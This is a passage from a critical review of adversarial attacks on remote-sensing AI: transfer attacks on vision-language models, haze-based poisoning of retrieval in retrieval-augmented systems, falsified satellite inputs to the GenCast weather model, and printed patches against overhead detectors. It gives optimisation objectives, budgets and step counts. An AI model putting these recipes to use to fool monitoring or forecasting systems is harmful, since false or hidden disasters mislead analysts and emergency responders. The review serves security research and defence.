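Here g and g_target are the two summaries, p_i is the description of a chosen patch and r_i is the blend it should resemble. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so a perfect imitation would have a loss of zero. The attack averages over the five encoders, which makes it less likely to rely on a quirk of a single encoder.

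The attack then takes 300 steps of 1/255, with the total change to each pixel limited to ε = 16/255. A pixel could reach that limit in 16 steps, so most of the steps adjust the perturbation within it. Before each step, the attack randomly shuffles blocks of the image so that the perturbation does not depend on one exact layout.

To test the attack, Fu and colleagues paired 500 pictures from UCM, a set of American aerial photographs, with 500 from another dataset, SIRI-WHU. They asked each vision-language model to describe the altered picture in one concise sentence. A language model then scored how similar that sentence was to the same vision-language model's description of the real target picture, and the attack counted as a success if the score exceeded 0.5. In the table, GeoChat and TeoChat are specialized for remote sensing, and the others are general-purpose models.

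| Model under attack | UCM picture steered towards SIRI-WHU | SIRI-WHU picture steered towards UCM |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.2% | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50.0% | 70.6% |
| GeoChat | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| TeoChat | 70.8% | 72.6% |

Without an attack, no picture passed the judge's similarity threshold of 0.5, and the average similarity was between 0.08 and 0.17. But the threshold is lenient, because a description could pass by including some of the target's features while keeping part of the truth. The score also does not measure whether an analyst would have acted differently. The choice of threshold matters most for GPT-5-mini, whose average similarity was 0.50 in one direction and 0.61 in the other. A slightly stricter threshold might lower its success rates considerably.

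Keeping GPT-5-mini's parameters private did not protect it. GPT-5-mini is a small commercial model from 2025, and OpenAI has released newer ones since, so this experiment does not show how well the same pictures would work on current models.

Steering individual patches, the method's main novelty, explains only part of its success. When the attack matched only whole-picture features, it still worked on 42.2% of pictures for GPT-5-mini, compared with 50.0% for the full method. AttackVLM, an older method that also matches whole-picture features, worked on 8.8% with the same five encoders. Much of the difference between 8.8% and 42.2% probably comes from the random shuffling, which Fu and colleagues credit for the strong results of another rival method.

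Fu and colleagues also conclude that the specialist models are more vulnerable than the general ones, based on a second task in which the models had to choose a scene category. The captioning results do not support this conclusion, since all three open general-purpose models in the table were fooled more often than either specialist. It is therefore unclear whether training on overhead images made the specialists more vulnerable, though it did not make them safe.

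### Why the two studies disagree about transfer

Secrecy looks like a nearly complete defence in the first study and barely a defence in the second, partly because the two studies measure the effect of attacks differently. Yu, Xu and Ghamisi report how much the F-score falls, while Fu and colleagues report how many pictures pass a threshold. A 4% loss of F-score and a 50% success rate are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly.

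The limits on how much an attack may change the input also differ by a factor of eight. A higher limit should help an attacker who has to guess at the target model, but larger changes are easier to see, especially on smooth surfaces such as water.

The larger budget was not enough by itself, though. When Fu and colleagues ran AttackVLM with one encoder at a time at the same 16/255, it succeeded on only 2% to 12% of pictures for GPT-5-mini. GeoThreat's attack was designed to transfer, with several surrogates, 300 steps and random shuffling, whereas Yu, Xu and Ghamisi tested whether an ordinary white-box attack transferred. Xu and Ghamisi had more than doubled transfer success in 2022 by redesigning the attack, so a determined attacker could probably do far better than 4.4%.

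Shared components also matter, because LLaVA-1.5 and GeoChat both process images with a CLIP encoder, which GeoThreat's surrogates closely resemble. OpenAI has not published the design of GPT-5-mini, so outsiders cannot tell how far shared components explain the result on that model.

A third experiment helps separate these causes. In *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, Bai, Tian and colleagues kept the budget at 16/255 and used one surrogate at a time, first with shared weights and then without. Their attacker knows only which public model the target's developers started from. The attacker downloads that model, which was trained on everyday photographs from ImageNet, and picks 12 of its internal units. Using 5,000 of those photographs and no aerial images, the attacker computes a single pattern that pushes the units about ten standard deviations above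 their normal level, then adds it to every aerial photograph.

The first target models reused most of the downloaded layers, with only the last one or few retrained to recognise types of land use. Their accuracy fell by 75 to 80 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset. The accuracy of one ResNet50 fell from 94% to 14%. Patterns made by the same procedure lowered the accuracy of networks with a different design by about 48 points on one dataset and 60 on the other. Shared weights therefore added 20 to 30 points to the drop, but most of the drop occurred without them.

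Some of these other networks were smaller or larger versions of the surrogate's design, and at least the ResNet and VGG networks had also started from ImageNet, so Bai and colleagues go too far in describing them as having nothing in common with the surrogate. They also did not test a target whose developers had retrained every layer, and such retraining might have weakened the attack. Still, an agency with a secret model built on public weights should worry about an attacker much like theirs, who needed neither the agency's images nor its list of classes.

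| | Yu, Xu and Ghamisi | Bai and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget ε | 2/255 | 16/255 | 16/255 |
| Surrogate | One change detector | One public model | Five CLIP encoders |
| Task | Label the change at every pixel | One label per image | One-sentence description |
| Goal | Any error | Any error | A chosen wrong answer |
| Measure | Share of F-score lost | Points of accuracy lost | Share of images above the judge's threshold |
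| Result on transfer | 4.4% on average | 75–80 with shared weights, 48–60 without | 50–88% |

The task probably explains some of the difference. To ruin a change map, an attack has to cause errors at many pixels, whereas a label or short description depends on the image as a whole. Xu and Ghamisi likewise found segmentation harder to attack than scene classification. The difference in the attacks' goals should have the opposite effect, because causing one chosen error is harder than causing any error, and this makes GeoThreat's results more striking.

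A direct test would be to attack the six change detectors with several surrogates at once, at both 2/255 and 16/255, but none of these studies did so. Yu, Xu and Ghamisi warn against treating weak transfer as security, since they did not try stronger surrogates, attacks designed to transfer, or queries to the target. A defender would be safer assuming that secrecy helps much less against a prepared attacker than against a careless one, particularly if the model's encoder is public.

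### Foundation models and shared encoders

Geo-foundation models make shared encoders more common, because many developers adapt the same one. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) demonstrates the risk of sharing an encoder in experiments outside remote sensing. The attack disturbs the features that the encoder produces, without targeting a particular task. One altered image could mislead both a classifier and a segmentation model that relied on the encoder DINOv2. If an agency used one encoder for flood mapping and ship detection, a single perturbation might likewise spoil both.

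In *REOBench*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested Earth-observation foundation models against ordinary image faults instead of attacks. They applied twelve kinds of corruption across six tasks and found that performance dropped significantly, though vision-language models held up better than the rest. They did not optimise the corruptions against any model, so a model that did well on REOBench could still be easy to fool on purpose, and the vision-language models' better results do not contradict GeoThreat.

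### Perturbations that imitate heat and haze

Some attackers change an image visibly but try to make the change look natural. For example, *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* uses computer-drawn fog against scene classifiers. Two other experiments from 2026 use the same idea against models that link images with text, and both show how much the results depend on the choice of baseline.

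In *AirflowAttack*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) computed a single pattern, resembling the mixing of warm and cool air, to add to every infrared image. They designed it using one CLIP model and tested it on that model and four others, including RemoteCLIP and GeoRSCLIP, both adapted to overhead images. They counted any change in a model's label as a success, and the average success rate was 48.5%.

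The budget was 100/255, or 39% of the full brightness range. With changes that large, an attacker hardly needs an optimised pattern. Plain stripes that imitate a sensor fault changed 37.0% of the labels within the same budget. On the largest of the five models, the optimised pattern changed 38.3% of the labels and simulated turbulence changed 36.9%. Su and colleagues did not require the original label to be correct, so some of the successful attacks may have replaced one wrong answer with another.

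The experiment's images may not all be infrared. The researchers took them from five public collections and removed files whose names or metadata mentioned ordinary colour, but a colour image may not be labelled as one. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about thermal sensors in particular, even if the models' outputs did change.

In full vision-language models, the pattern reduced scene-classification accuracy by up to 38.2% of its original value. Some models also became more confident in their interpretation of the heat and described the added pattern as real evidence of temperature differences or convection. An analyst who asks a model to explain its answer to catch mistakes could get a plausible physical explanation of something that does not exist.

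*From Clouds to Hallucinations* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the retrieval step of retrieval-augmented generation. Some systems use this method to look up written records that match an image, such as captions or disaster reports, before a language model answers a question about it. The attack, CloudWeb, adds haze and cloud to the image and searches for the combination of opacity, texture and other settings that brings up records about weather rather than about the scene.

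When GeoRSCLIP did the matching, the attack raised the share of images with a weather record among the top five matches from 0.71% to 43.29%. With the same kind of artificial cloud but without optimised settings, the share was 16.43%. The optimised attack was much less effective on RemoteCLIP, where the share was 8.57%. The attacker needs an offline copy of the encoders that do the matching, so these results provide little evidence about systems whose encoders are secret.

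Han and colleagues also tested blurred images as a control. Blurring changed the top match for 83% to 97% of queries, depending on the model, but almost never brought up weather records. Su and colleagues had reported that their heat pattern changed the nearest caption for 94% to 99% of images, and presented this as evidence of strong transfer. Since blurring can do nearly the same on a similar test, their result mainly shows that the nearest caption is easy to change.

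CloudWeb clearly does more than disturb the search, but it is debatable how false the new evidence is. An image with added haze does look hazy, so a record about haze is a reasonable match. The harm comes when that record displaces the one about flooded houses, or when the language model reports bad weather on a clear day.

Han and colleagues checked for changes in the final answers on only 303 of the 700 images, those for which the attack had already brought up weather records with GeoRSCLIP. Their figures for false answers therefore apply only to cases where the first step succeeded. If a language model repeated the false weather in half of those cases, the full attack would have worked on about 22% of the 700 images.

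## Simulated attacks on the scene and on sensor data

An attacker can change the scene itself, for example by painting a roof, without touching the image file. Researchers simulate such attacks by editing the file, but they allow only edits that imitate something the attacker could do in the world, such as pasting a coloured square onto a building or adding the echoes of four metal reflectors to a radar image. They leave the rest of the image as the sensor recorded it. The attack then has to work under conditions that the attacker does not control, such as the angle of view and the light.

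### Designing for many views at once

An ordinary attack optimises a pattern for one exact image. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, start from the observation that such patterns often stop working when the camera moves or the light changes. Their remedy, Expectation Over Transformation, is to optimise the average result over many viewing conditions:

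maximise the average over t of [ log P(y_target | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here x is the original object and x′ the altered one. Each t is a randomly chosen viewing condition, such as a rotation, distance or change of brightness. P is the probability the model assigns to the attacker's chosen label, d measures how different the two versions look, and λ sets the weight of that difference.

At every step, the computer draws new conditions and averages the gradients across them. Changes that help from one angle but hurt from another tend to cancel out, leaving those that help from most angles. A wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object, which is easier to see.

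Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern designed this way and photographed it 100 times. The model classified it as a rifle in 82 photographs and as a turtle in only two. An attack designed in simulation can therefore work on a real object, at least at close range and when the designer has allowed for the printer's colour errors, as this team did.

### One patch, many passes

In their 2018 study, Czaja and colleagues adapted the idea to satellites. Instead of inventing random conditions, they used real images of the same place on different dates, which also capture growing crops and changing shadows. They looked for the single patch r that minimises

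Σᵢ L( xᵢ ⊕ tᵢ(r), target ) + a penalty for visibility

Here xᵢ is the i-th image of the place, tᵢ(r) is the patch scaled to that image's resolution, and ⊕ means pasting the patch over the scene. L is low when the model gives the target label.

The experiment used 66 image sequences from Functional Map of the World, a public collection of satellite images labelled by land use. Each sequence had at least eight usable images, all of which the model classified correctly before the attack. The attacker knew the model's parameters and wanted it to classify the scene as "crop field", "hospital", "office building" or "park". The patch was a flat square of coloured cells, each half a metre wide, in the centre of the scene.

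| Width of patch | Target label, designed on one image | Target label, designed on four | Any wrong label, designed on one | Any wrong label, designed on four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 11.9% | 31.3% | 38.1% | 51.7% |
| 40 m | 15.5% | 44.5% | 43.2% | 61.5% |
| 50 m | 19.2% | 53.1% | 50.8% | 67.3% |

Designing the patch on four images instead of one helped the attacker more than making it 20 metres wider. But Czaja and colleagues measured success over whole sequences, apparently including the images on which they had designed the patch. In a sequence of eight, a patch that worked only on its design images would score 12.5% with one such image and 50% with four, which is close to the results for the target label. The table is therefore weak evidence of how well a patch would work on the satellite's next pass, which is what an attacker needs to know.

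The rates for any wrong label are higher, but the pattern may not have caused all of those errors. An opaque square 50 metres wide also hides part of what the model is trying to recognise, and the experiment did not include a plain square of the same size for comparison.

A patch can stop working when the scene barely changes. In one sequence of helipad images, a patch designed on the first image made the model answer "office building", which was wrong but not the intended label. In the second image, which looks much the same, the model answered "helipad" despite the patch. Large sites such as stadiums were also hard to attack, probably because the software shrinks every scene to the same size, which leaves the patch with fewer pixels.

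An attacker can practise on images from earlier passes but must commit to one pattern before seeing the new ones. How much this helps the defender depends on how they use the labels from each pass. If a patch succeeds on 53.1% of passes, and the passes are independent, as in the earlier example of the painted roof, it would succeed on all eight only about 0.6% of the time. An operator who investigates every disagreement between passes would therefore almost certainly notice something. A majority vote discards much of this information, and an operator who accepts whatever label wins more than half of the eight passes would end up with the attacker's label about 43% of the time.

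### Paint that must look like cloud

Du and colleagues modeled materials more carefully in their simulated attack on a satellite's cloud detector. They bought 80 samples of exterior paint, measured the light each one reflected, and converted the measurements into Sentinel-2's 13 bands. They then limited each pixel of the adversarial pattern to a mixture of those paints. The pattern covered less than 4% of the scene, whereas the detector was supposed to report cloud when clouds covered more than 70%.

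They tested it on 400 clear scenes, all of which the detector had recognised as clear before the attack:

| Limits on the pattern | Scenes still recognised as clear |
|---|---|
| No limit on materials | 3% |
| Mixtures of the 80 paints | 12% |
| Mixtures close to a single paint | 19% |
| The same, camouflaged against hills | 28% |
| The same, camouflaged against desert | 37% |

The attack became weaker with each change that made the pattern more practical to paint and hide, but it still worked most of the time. Camouflage weakened it surprisingly little because the detector used only three bands, and blue was the only one visible to people. The attacker could try to imitate cloud in the near-infrared while the paint still looked like sand.

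The attack did badly when Du and colleagues trained a detector on all 13 bands. That detector still recognised 96% of scenes as clear when faced with a pattern designed against it, compared with 19% in the previous attack under the same limits. This supports the earlier point that extra bands make physical attacks harder.

The attacker could not easily make the four-square-kilometre pattern less conspicuous by dividing it up. When four smaller squares covered the same total area, the model still recognised 62% of scenes as clear if the squares were close together and 87% if they were far apart.

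The simulation approximated some of the physics. Mixing wet paints does not simply average their colours, though an attacker could paint separate stripes within each 20-metre pixel and let the sensor average them. The simulation accounted for the colour of sunlight but represented other changes in lighting only by random noise and changes in brightness, whereas real air would alter the bands by different amounts.

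### Could anyone make the fog?

*Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (April 2026) presents FogFool, a simulated fog attack that looks more natural than a painted square. The fog was optimised on three surrogate models and tested on five others. On the NWPU dataset, it changed the label of 83.74% of the images that those five had classified correctly. On UCM, the rate was 51.58%, barely above the 50.60% for the best rival attack. Because FogFool has no perturbation budget, these comparisons are not between attacks of equal strength.

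Fog by itself did little harm. When the researchers added fog of the same density without optimising it, most models kept more than 90% of their original accuracy. The optimisation did the damage, and its contribution to the image is small. The final image is 60% fog layer and 40% original scene, and the fog layer is 80% adjustable mask and 20% plain white. The attack takes 20 steps of 1/255 on the mask. Leaving aside some smoothing, it can therefore move a pixel away from ordinary fog by at most

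20/255 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 9.6/255

FogFool is much like the small perturbations in the previous section, applied to a scene that has already lost 60% of its contrast. To reproduce it outdoors, an attacker would have to control the small differences in the fog's density. UCM's pixels are about 30 centimetres wide, so the fog would need the right detail at a scale of about a metre, across a square almost 80 metres wide. The mask, as defined, can also take different values in red, green and blue, which real fog could hardly match.

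The researchers did no outdoor test and propose no way to produce the fog, so FogFool remains an attack on the image file.

*SAIPAS* notes that researchers routinely call their attacks on radar recognition physical, although no one has demonstrated one on a real radar system. Its own attack is also simulated, but the simulation is unusually thorough. It calculates the echo from each reflector at different viewing angles and then processes it as radar software would process a real echo. With four reflectors, the simulated attack fooled the model 69.1% of the time. This makes it a good candidate for a field test, which is still needed to show whether it works on real radar.

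### Inventing and hiding storms

An attacker may falsify measurements instead of altering the scene. AI weather models start from a grid of numbers that describes the current atmosphere. Forecasting agencies produce this grid by data assimilation, which blends readings from satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations with a recent short-range forecast. Satellites supply about 90% of the data.

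In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) studied what an attacker controlling one of roughly 100 weather satellites could do to GenCast, a leading forecasting model from Google. They limited the attacker's noise to 0.25% of the standard deviation of the usual short-range forecast error. This limit applies to the size of the changes, which can be spread over the whole globe, although the abstract describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements.

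The team chose 100 large towns and cities, picked a random date in 2022 for each, and tried to make GenCast forecast extreme weather there two days ahead. On average, about a third of the permitted noise was enough to produce a forecast of extreme wind or heat, and less than a fifth was enough for extreme rain. At the full limit, the attack added 111 kilometres per hour to the forecast wind, 24.6°C to the temperature or 221 millimetres to the 12-hour rainfall. A forecaster would probably question a sudden 25°C rise in a city's forecast temperature, so a sensible attacker would aim for a smaller change.

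The simulated attacks also hid real disasters from forecasts in three historical cases. They removed the rain of Cyclone Amphan (2020) from the target region, erased a 2006 European heat wave, and moved Hurricane Katrina's landfall away from New Orleans. The forecast that hid the heat wave was implausible, with summer temperatures of 5 to 10°C around the North Sea, though an attacker could aim for a more believable figure. Three selected cases show that such attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed.

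Imgrund and colleagues then calculated how often a statistical test would detect the extra noise if the defender knew exactly how much to expect. It would do so about 3% of the time for wind and temperature and 0.2% of the time for rain. This evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that statistical detection is not viable. Their test measures only the total amount of noise, and they did not try comparing the suspect satellite's readings with those from other satellites before blending them.

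The main doubt about the attack is that assimilation might scramble the pattern. Imgrund and colleagues altered the finished grid, whereas a real attacker would alter one satellite's readings before assimilation. They argue that their noise limit is well below the influence of an average satellite. But a small perturbation is powerful because of its precise direction, as the linear classifier showed, and an attacker with enough influence over the grid could not necessarily set every value in it. The researchers acknowledge this gap between their test and a real attack, and expect it to shrink as AI models learn to forecast directly from raw observations.

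They used GenCast's published parameters. Without them, an attacker who learned by trial and error would need 500 days to make 1,000 attempts, at one every 12 hours. The attacker would also have to keep up the deception as new forecasts replaced old ones, although errors carried over from one forecast to the next might help.

For now, the researchers recommend delaying large-scale use of AI forecasts unless the data sources are fully trustworthy. Checking every extreme forecast against a conventional physics-based one would expose some fake storms, but it would miss a storm that an attack had hidden, because a calm forecast would not trigger the check.

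Other researchers have since attacked different forecasting models. *FABLE* (2025) describes an attack on the forecast for a chosen area, and *Forecasting Fails* (2025) one that alters the starting conditions of models such as FourCastNet. The weakness is therefore unlikely to be specific to GenCast, but these attacks also assume that the attacker can already alter the model's input, which is difficult to do.

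### False fires in a copy of NASA's system

Salkield and colleagues examined that earlier step in *Firefly*, their study of insecure satellite downlinks. They chose NASA's FIRMS, a service that maps active fires and sends alerts to users in more than 160 countries. In a laboratory, they ran the software NASA uses on archived data that they had altered. They made the resulting maps show false fires and omit real ones, and found that hiding fires was easier than inventing them.

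Fake fires in satellite data could draw crews away from real ones, and hiding real fires could delay the response. The damage could also spread widely because a few ground stations supply many other services. Some satellites launched as recently as 2022 do not authenticate the data they send down, and operators cannot easily upgrade a satellite already in orbit.

Salkield and colleagues showed what the software would do with false data and argued on engineering grounds that an attacker could deliver it by radio. They did not broadcast to a working ground station, and they leave tests on real receivers to later work. An attacker would have to transmit near the station, which makes them easier to trace, and operators can compare copies of the data received at different stations. *SATversary* (2025) examines another defence, recognising a satellite by the quirks of its transmitter, and finds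 ways to attack it.

FIRMS detects fires with fixed rules, not a trained model, so *Firefly* is not evidence that AI is easy to fool. It is relevant because a trained model or a human analyst would receive the same false readings. The weather attack needs subtle changes, and those in *Firefly* were much cruder. *Firefly* therefore does not show that an attacker who controls a satellite's data can also control the grid, a step that Imgrund and colleagues left open.

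### What the computer leaves out

Simulations of painted and printed patterns leave out many real-world conditions, and these omissions mostly favour the attacker. Czaja and colleagues assumed that the ground was flat and that every pixel showed either patch or background. In real images, pixels at the edge of a patch show a mixture of the two. This mixing matters little for a patch 100 pixels wide, but in a Sentinel-2 image of the 60-by-40-metre hall from the earlier example, 16 of the roof's 24 pixels are on its edge.

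They also kept only images in which the sun stood at least 60 degrees above the horizon, to avoid extreme lighting. Much further north than Dublin, the sun never gets that high. A patch for a site in northern Russia would have to work among much longer shadows, and on snow for part of the year. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) adds that haze can weaken a pattern's appearance over the long distance to the camera.

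The images in each sequence did not line up exactly, so the simulated patch landed in a slightly different place each time. A real painted patch would stay in place, so this error put the attacker at a disadvantage.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, tried to include some of the missing constraints in the simulation. They studied decals on vehicle roofs, seen from almost directly above. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find out which colours their printer could produce, and limited each decal to the size of a flat panel. They also blurred the design to match what a camera could resolve. A decal two metres wide and 256 cells across would cover only about 36 pixels in their images, so most of its fine detail would never reach the model.

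Restricting the colours made the decal more effective against three of six segmentation models and less effective against some other models. Subtracting a fixed amount from a simulation's success rate therefore cannot correct for its lack of realism.

Shrestha and colleagues also compared each decal with a control of the same size, which the 2018 study did not do. Much of the decals' apparent success against object detectors would have occurred with any object on the roof. After they subtracted the control's effect, no decal increased the success rate against a detector by more than 2.6 percentage points.

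Whether a person would notice an attack is harder to simulate. Czaja and colleagues penalised conspicuous patches and considered one of the results reasonably subtle, but they did not ask image analysts whether they would have spotted it. Tampering may be harder to notice in radar images, which, as *SAIPAS* points out, people find hard to read and rely more on software to interpret. It may be harder still to notice in weather data, because a forecaster does not inspect millions of grid values one by one.

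Shrestha and colleagues printed their decals and photographed them. They detected no effect on the model, but the test was too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate that the simulation had predicted. The results were compatible with a rate of up to 13.3%.

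## Field trials with printed patterns

Five years earlier, Du and colleagues had tried printed patches on full-sized cars outdoors. Newer detectors have since superseded the one they studied, YOLOv3, but their study remains the clearest evidence that a printed pattern can affect an overhead detector outside the laboratory.

### Three cars at two sites

YOLOv3 gives each candidate box an objectness score between 0 and 1, which is its confidence that the box contains an object. The team took a version trained on everyday photographs and trained it further on about 20,000 overhead images of cars. For the trials, they photographed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park with about 400 spaces from a drone at 60 metres. They used three cars of their own, one grey, one white and one blue.

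They designed two kinds of patch. The first was a rectangle of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for a car's roof. The second consisted of three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, so a driver could park between them without altering the car.

The attacker knew the detector's parameters and had hundreds of earlier images taken from the same viewpoints. The computer pasted the patch into these images at roughly its real size, varied its angle and brightness, and adjusted its pixels to minimise

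L(P) = highest objectness score + δ · unprintable colour + γ · roughness

Here P is the patch, and δ and γ weight the last two terms. The first term targets the highest score in the image because a single confident box is enough to reveal a car. The second measures how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest printable colour. The third adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smoother patterns that a distant camera can still resolve. Smoothness also mattered in digital tests. When *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) repeated the design without the third term, the strips lowered scores by 33% instead of 79%.

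### How far the scores fell

The outdoor results are ratios of the car's average score with the patch to its average score without it. A lower ratio means a stronger attack.

| Site | Car | Conditions | Roof patch | Strips around the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street | Grey | Parked, sun | 0.251 | 0.429 |
| Side street | Grey | Parked, shade | 0.255 | not tested |
| Side street | Grey | Moving | 0.343 | not tested |
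| Side street | White | Parked, sun | 0.285 | 0.748 |
| Side street | White | Parked, shade | 0.197 | not tested |
| Side street | White | Moving | 0.286 | not tested |
| Car park | Grey | Parked, sun | 0.509 | not tested |
| Car park | White | Parked, sun | 0.746 | not tested |
| Car park | Blue | Parked, shade | 0.208 | not tested |

The ratios run from 0.197 to 0.748, so scores fell by about 25% to 80%. (The paper's text gives the range as 25% to 85%, which does not match its own table.)

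A car can score lower and still be detected. If the detector reports anything that scores above 0.5, a car that normally scores 0.9 would drop to about 0.18 at the lowest ratio and be missed. At the highest ratio, it would still average 0.67, and the detector would usually report it.

Du and colleagues point out that the attack worked much better on the blue car than on the other two in the car park. But the blue car stood in the shade and the others in the sun, so colour may not explain the difference.

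The videos with patches contain 5,783 frames, which is less than four minutes of film at 25 frames per second. Each frame is nearly the same as the one before, so it is more realistic to treat the trial as eleven combinations of car, patch and conditions than as 5,783 separate tests.

The biggest gap is that the team tested only optimised patches outdoors, with no control, so nobody knows how much of the effect any colourful sheet of paper on the roof would have produced. On the computer, the team also tested patches of random colours. These cut scores by 51% in the car park images, compared with 88% for the optimised patches. In the side street, random roof patches cut scores by 29% and optimised ones by 71%. Outdoors, two of the three cars in the car park kept 51% and 75% of their scores with optimised patches, more than the 49% left by random patches on the computer. This comparison is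 unfavourable to the optimised patches, but it is rough because the two measures average the scores differently.

### Where the computer was a poor guide

In computer tests, the strips around the car achieved an average score reduction of 0.814, compared with 0.712 for the roof patch. Outdoors, the roof patch did better on both cars on which the team tried the two designs.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer* suggests that the strips depend on an exact arrangement of car, strip and background, which small placement errors or a different viewing angle can disrupt, while a roof patch moves with the car. This explanation is plausible but untested. The strips were also very narrow, since a 20-centimetre strip is barely more than one pixel wide at the 15-centimetre-per-pixel resolution of the car images used to train the detector.

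Du and colleagues also tried preparing the patches for bad weather by adding artificial snow, rain, fog and autumn colours during optimisation. This weakened the patches' effect on the detector's scores, even in test images with artificial weather, so the team left it out of the outdoor trial. The 2026 repeat also found a weaker effect on scores. But the weather-trained patches did more damage in all six comparisons of mean average precision, a standard measure of a detector's overall accuracy. The roof patch, for example, reduced mean average precision from 56.2% to 4.1% with weather training and to 6.0% without it. Whether weather training helps therefore depends on the measure, and an attacker would probably care more about missed cars than about average scores.

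The outdoor results in the 2026 paper are those of Du and colleagues, whom it credits in the heading of its table. Its frame counts are also theirs, and only its computer results are new. The paper can be mistaken for a second field trial, and Shrestha and colleagues cite it as an independent one.

### A complete failure in the desert

Adversarial patches performed poorly in an independent trial in California's Mojave Desert. For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used a drone to follow and film a Jeep around a property, mostly from 400 feet (122 metres). They fixed patches 4 feet (1.2 metres) wide to the roof and laid others along the route. The patches were meant to make the detector report false objects within them and miss real ones.

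The digital patches worked well. On one set of aerial images, the larger patch reduced a detector's precision score from 0.45 to zero, compared with 0.27 for a random patch. The team then tested printed patches by shooting 22 videos, some with patches in the scene and some without, but could not find a single frame in which a patch worked as intended.

Printed patterns can work at close range. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) lists examples on T-shirts, faces and a camera lens. The desert patches also caused false detections when the team photographed them close up with a phone, so the printing had not ruined them.

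Hartnett and colleagues suspect that scale was the problem. One patch was 160 pixels wide in satellite images at 30 centimetres per pixel, or 48 metres on the ground, but they printed it 40 times smaller. In a digital test, shrinking a patch by only about a tenth removed its effect. They optimised one patch to work at anything from half to double its size, without success, but a 40-fold difference is far outside that range.

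The desert team concluded that adversarial examples do not seem to pose an immediate threat to systems of this kind, but their trial is better evidence that a poorly prepared attacker will fail. Du and colleagues matched their patches to the size of real cars and rehearsed on images of the same sites, whereas the desert team used public datasets that only loosely resembled the desert. The detectors were also weak: the one trained on satellite images scored 0.05 on its own test set, where the winner of a public competition had scored 0.28.

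Even a well-prepared attacker might prefer to hide a Jeep under a camouflage net, which also works on people.

### Model aircraft and model cars

The strongest results come from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, China. In *CBA*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) printed patterns that surround an aircraft instead of covering it, and tested them on 18 model aircraft at 1:400 scale, using 20 detectors. Without a pattern, the detectors' average confidence was between 0.71 and almost 1. When the researchers tested each detector with the pattern they had designed using it, at least ten detectors found none of the aircraft.

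Patterns designed on one detector often worked on others. One designed on a small version of YOLOv5 hid every aircraft from seven other detectors. But a pattern designed on the older YOLOv2 lowered YOLOv3's average confidence only from 0.90 to 0.88.

This result complicates the finding from the strips around the cars. A pattern beside the target can evidently work in a real photograph if it is large and close enough. Size and position did not fully explain the effect, because a rival pattern of the same size in the same position hardly changed the detections.

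Lian and colleagues also tested, on aircraft, the older method that Du and colleagues had adapted for cars. Against YOLOv3, it lowered the average confidence from 0.90 to 0.81, or about 10%. The patch covered a different share of the target than in the earlier car trial, but the 25% to 80% falls in that trial clearly do not carry over to every object.

A review led by Shaohui Mei of the same university found that well-placed patches can be as effective as digital attacks, according to TUN's *Study Reveals AI in Remote Sensing is Highly Susceptible to Attacks*. The results with the model aircraft support that claim, but those with the Jeep do not.

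Nor do the two model cars that Shrestha and colleagues photographed in 2026. They took 24 pairs of pictures with and without a printed decal, of which 21 matched the heights in their simulation. The decal failed in all 21. It succeeded once in the other three, when the camera was closest. After no successes in n attempts, the highest success rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

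1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 21 failed attempts this gives the 13.3% mentioned earlier, and for 100 it would give about 3%. The team estimates that a proper test of the simulated rate needs roughly 100 pairs.

| Trial | Height | Target | Detector | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 40 and 60 m | Three cars | YOLOv3 | 11 combinations | Scores fell by 25–80% |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Mostly 122 m | One Jeep | Four versions of Faster R-CNN | 22 videos, with and without patches | No success |
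| Lian and colleagues | Tabletop scale, 1:400 | 18 model aircraft | 20 detectors | 18 aircraft per detector | At least ten detectors found no aircraft |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Equivalent to 21–49 m | Two model cars | RetinaNet | 21 pairs | No success |

The trials differ in too many ways to tell from the table which difference mattered most. None of them tested a vision-language model or used satellite photographs of a printed pattern.

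### From a drone to a satellite

Satellites orbit hundreds of kilometres up, but height alone does not make these trials irrelevant. If an object and its distance from the camera shrink by the same factor, it fills the same number of pixels, which is why scale models are useful at all. What matters most is the size of the pattern compared with the ground sample distance:

pixels across = width of pattern ÷ ground sample distance

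For a patch 1.2 metres wide, this gives:

| Ground sample distance | Pixels across | Pixels covered by a square patch |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm | 8 | 64 |
| 30 cm | 4 | 16 |
| 3 m | 0.4 | 0.16 |

At a resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel, about the best that WorldView-3 offers, the roof patch from the car trial would be about 4 pixels long and 3 wide. Its digital design had 32,000 pixels, so each pixel of the satellite image would blend nearly 3,000 of them into one colour. At 3 metres per pixel, a square patch would cover 16% of a single pixel and could only tint it. The car itself would be less than two pixels long, so the detector would have little to find even without a patch.

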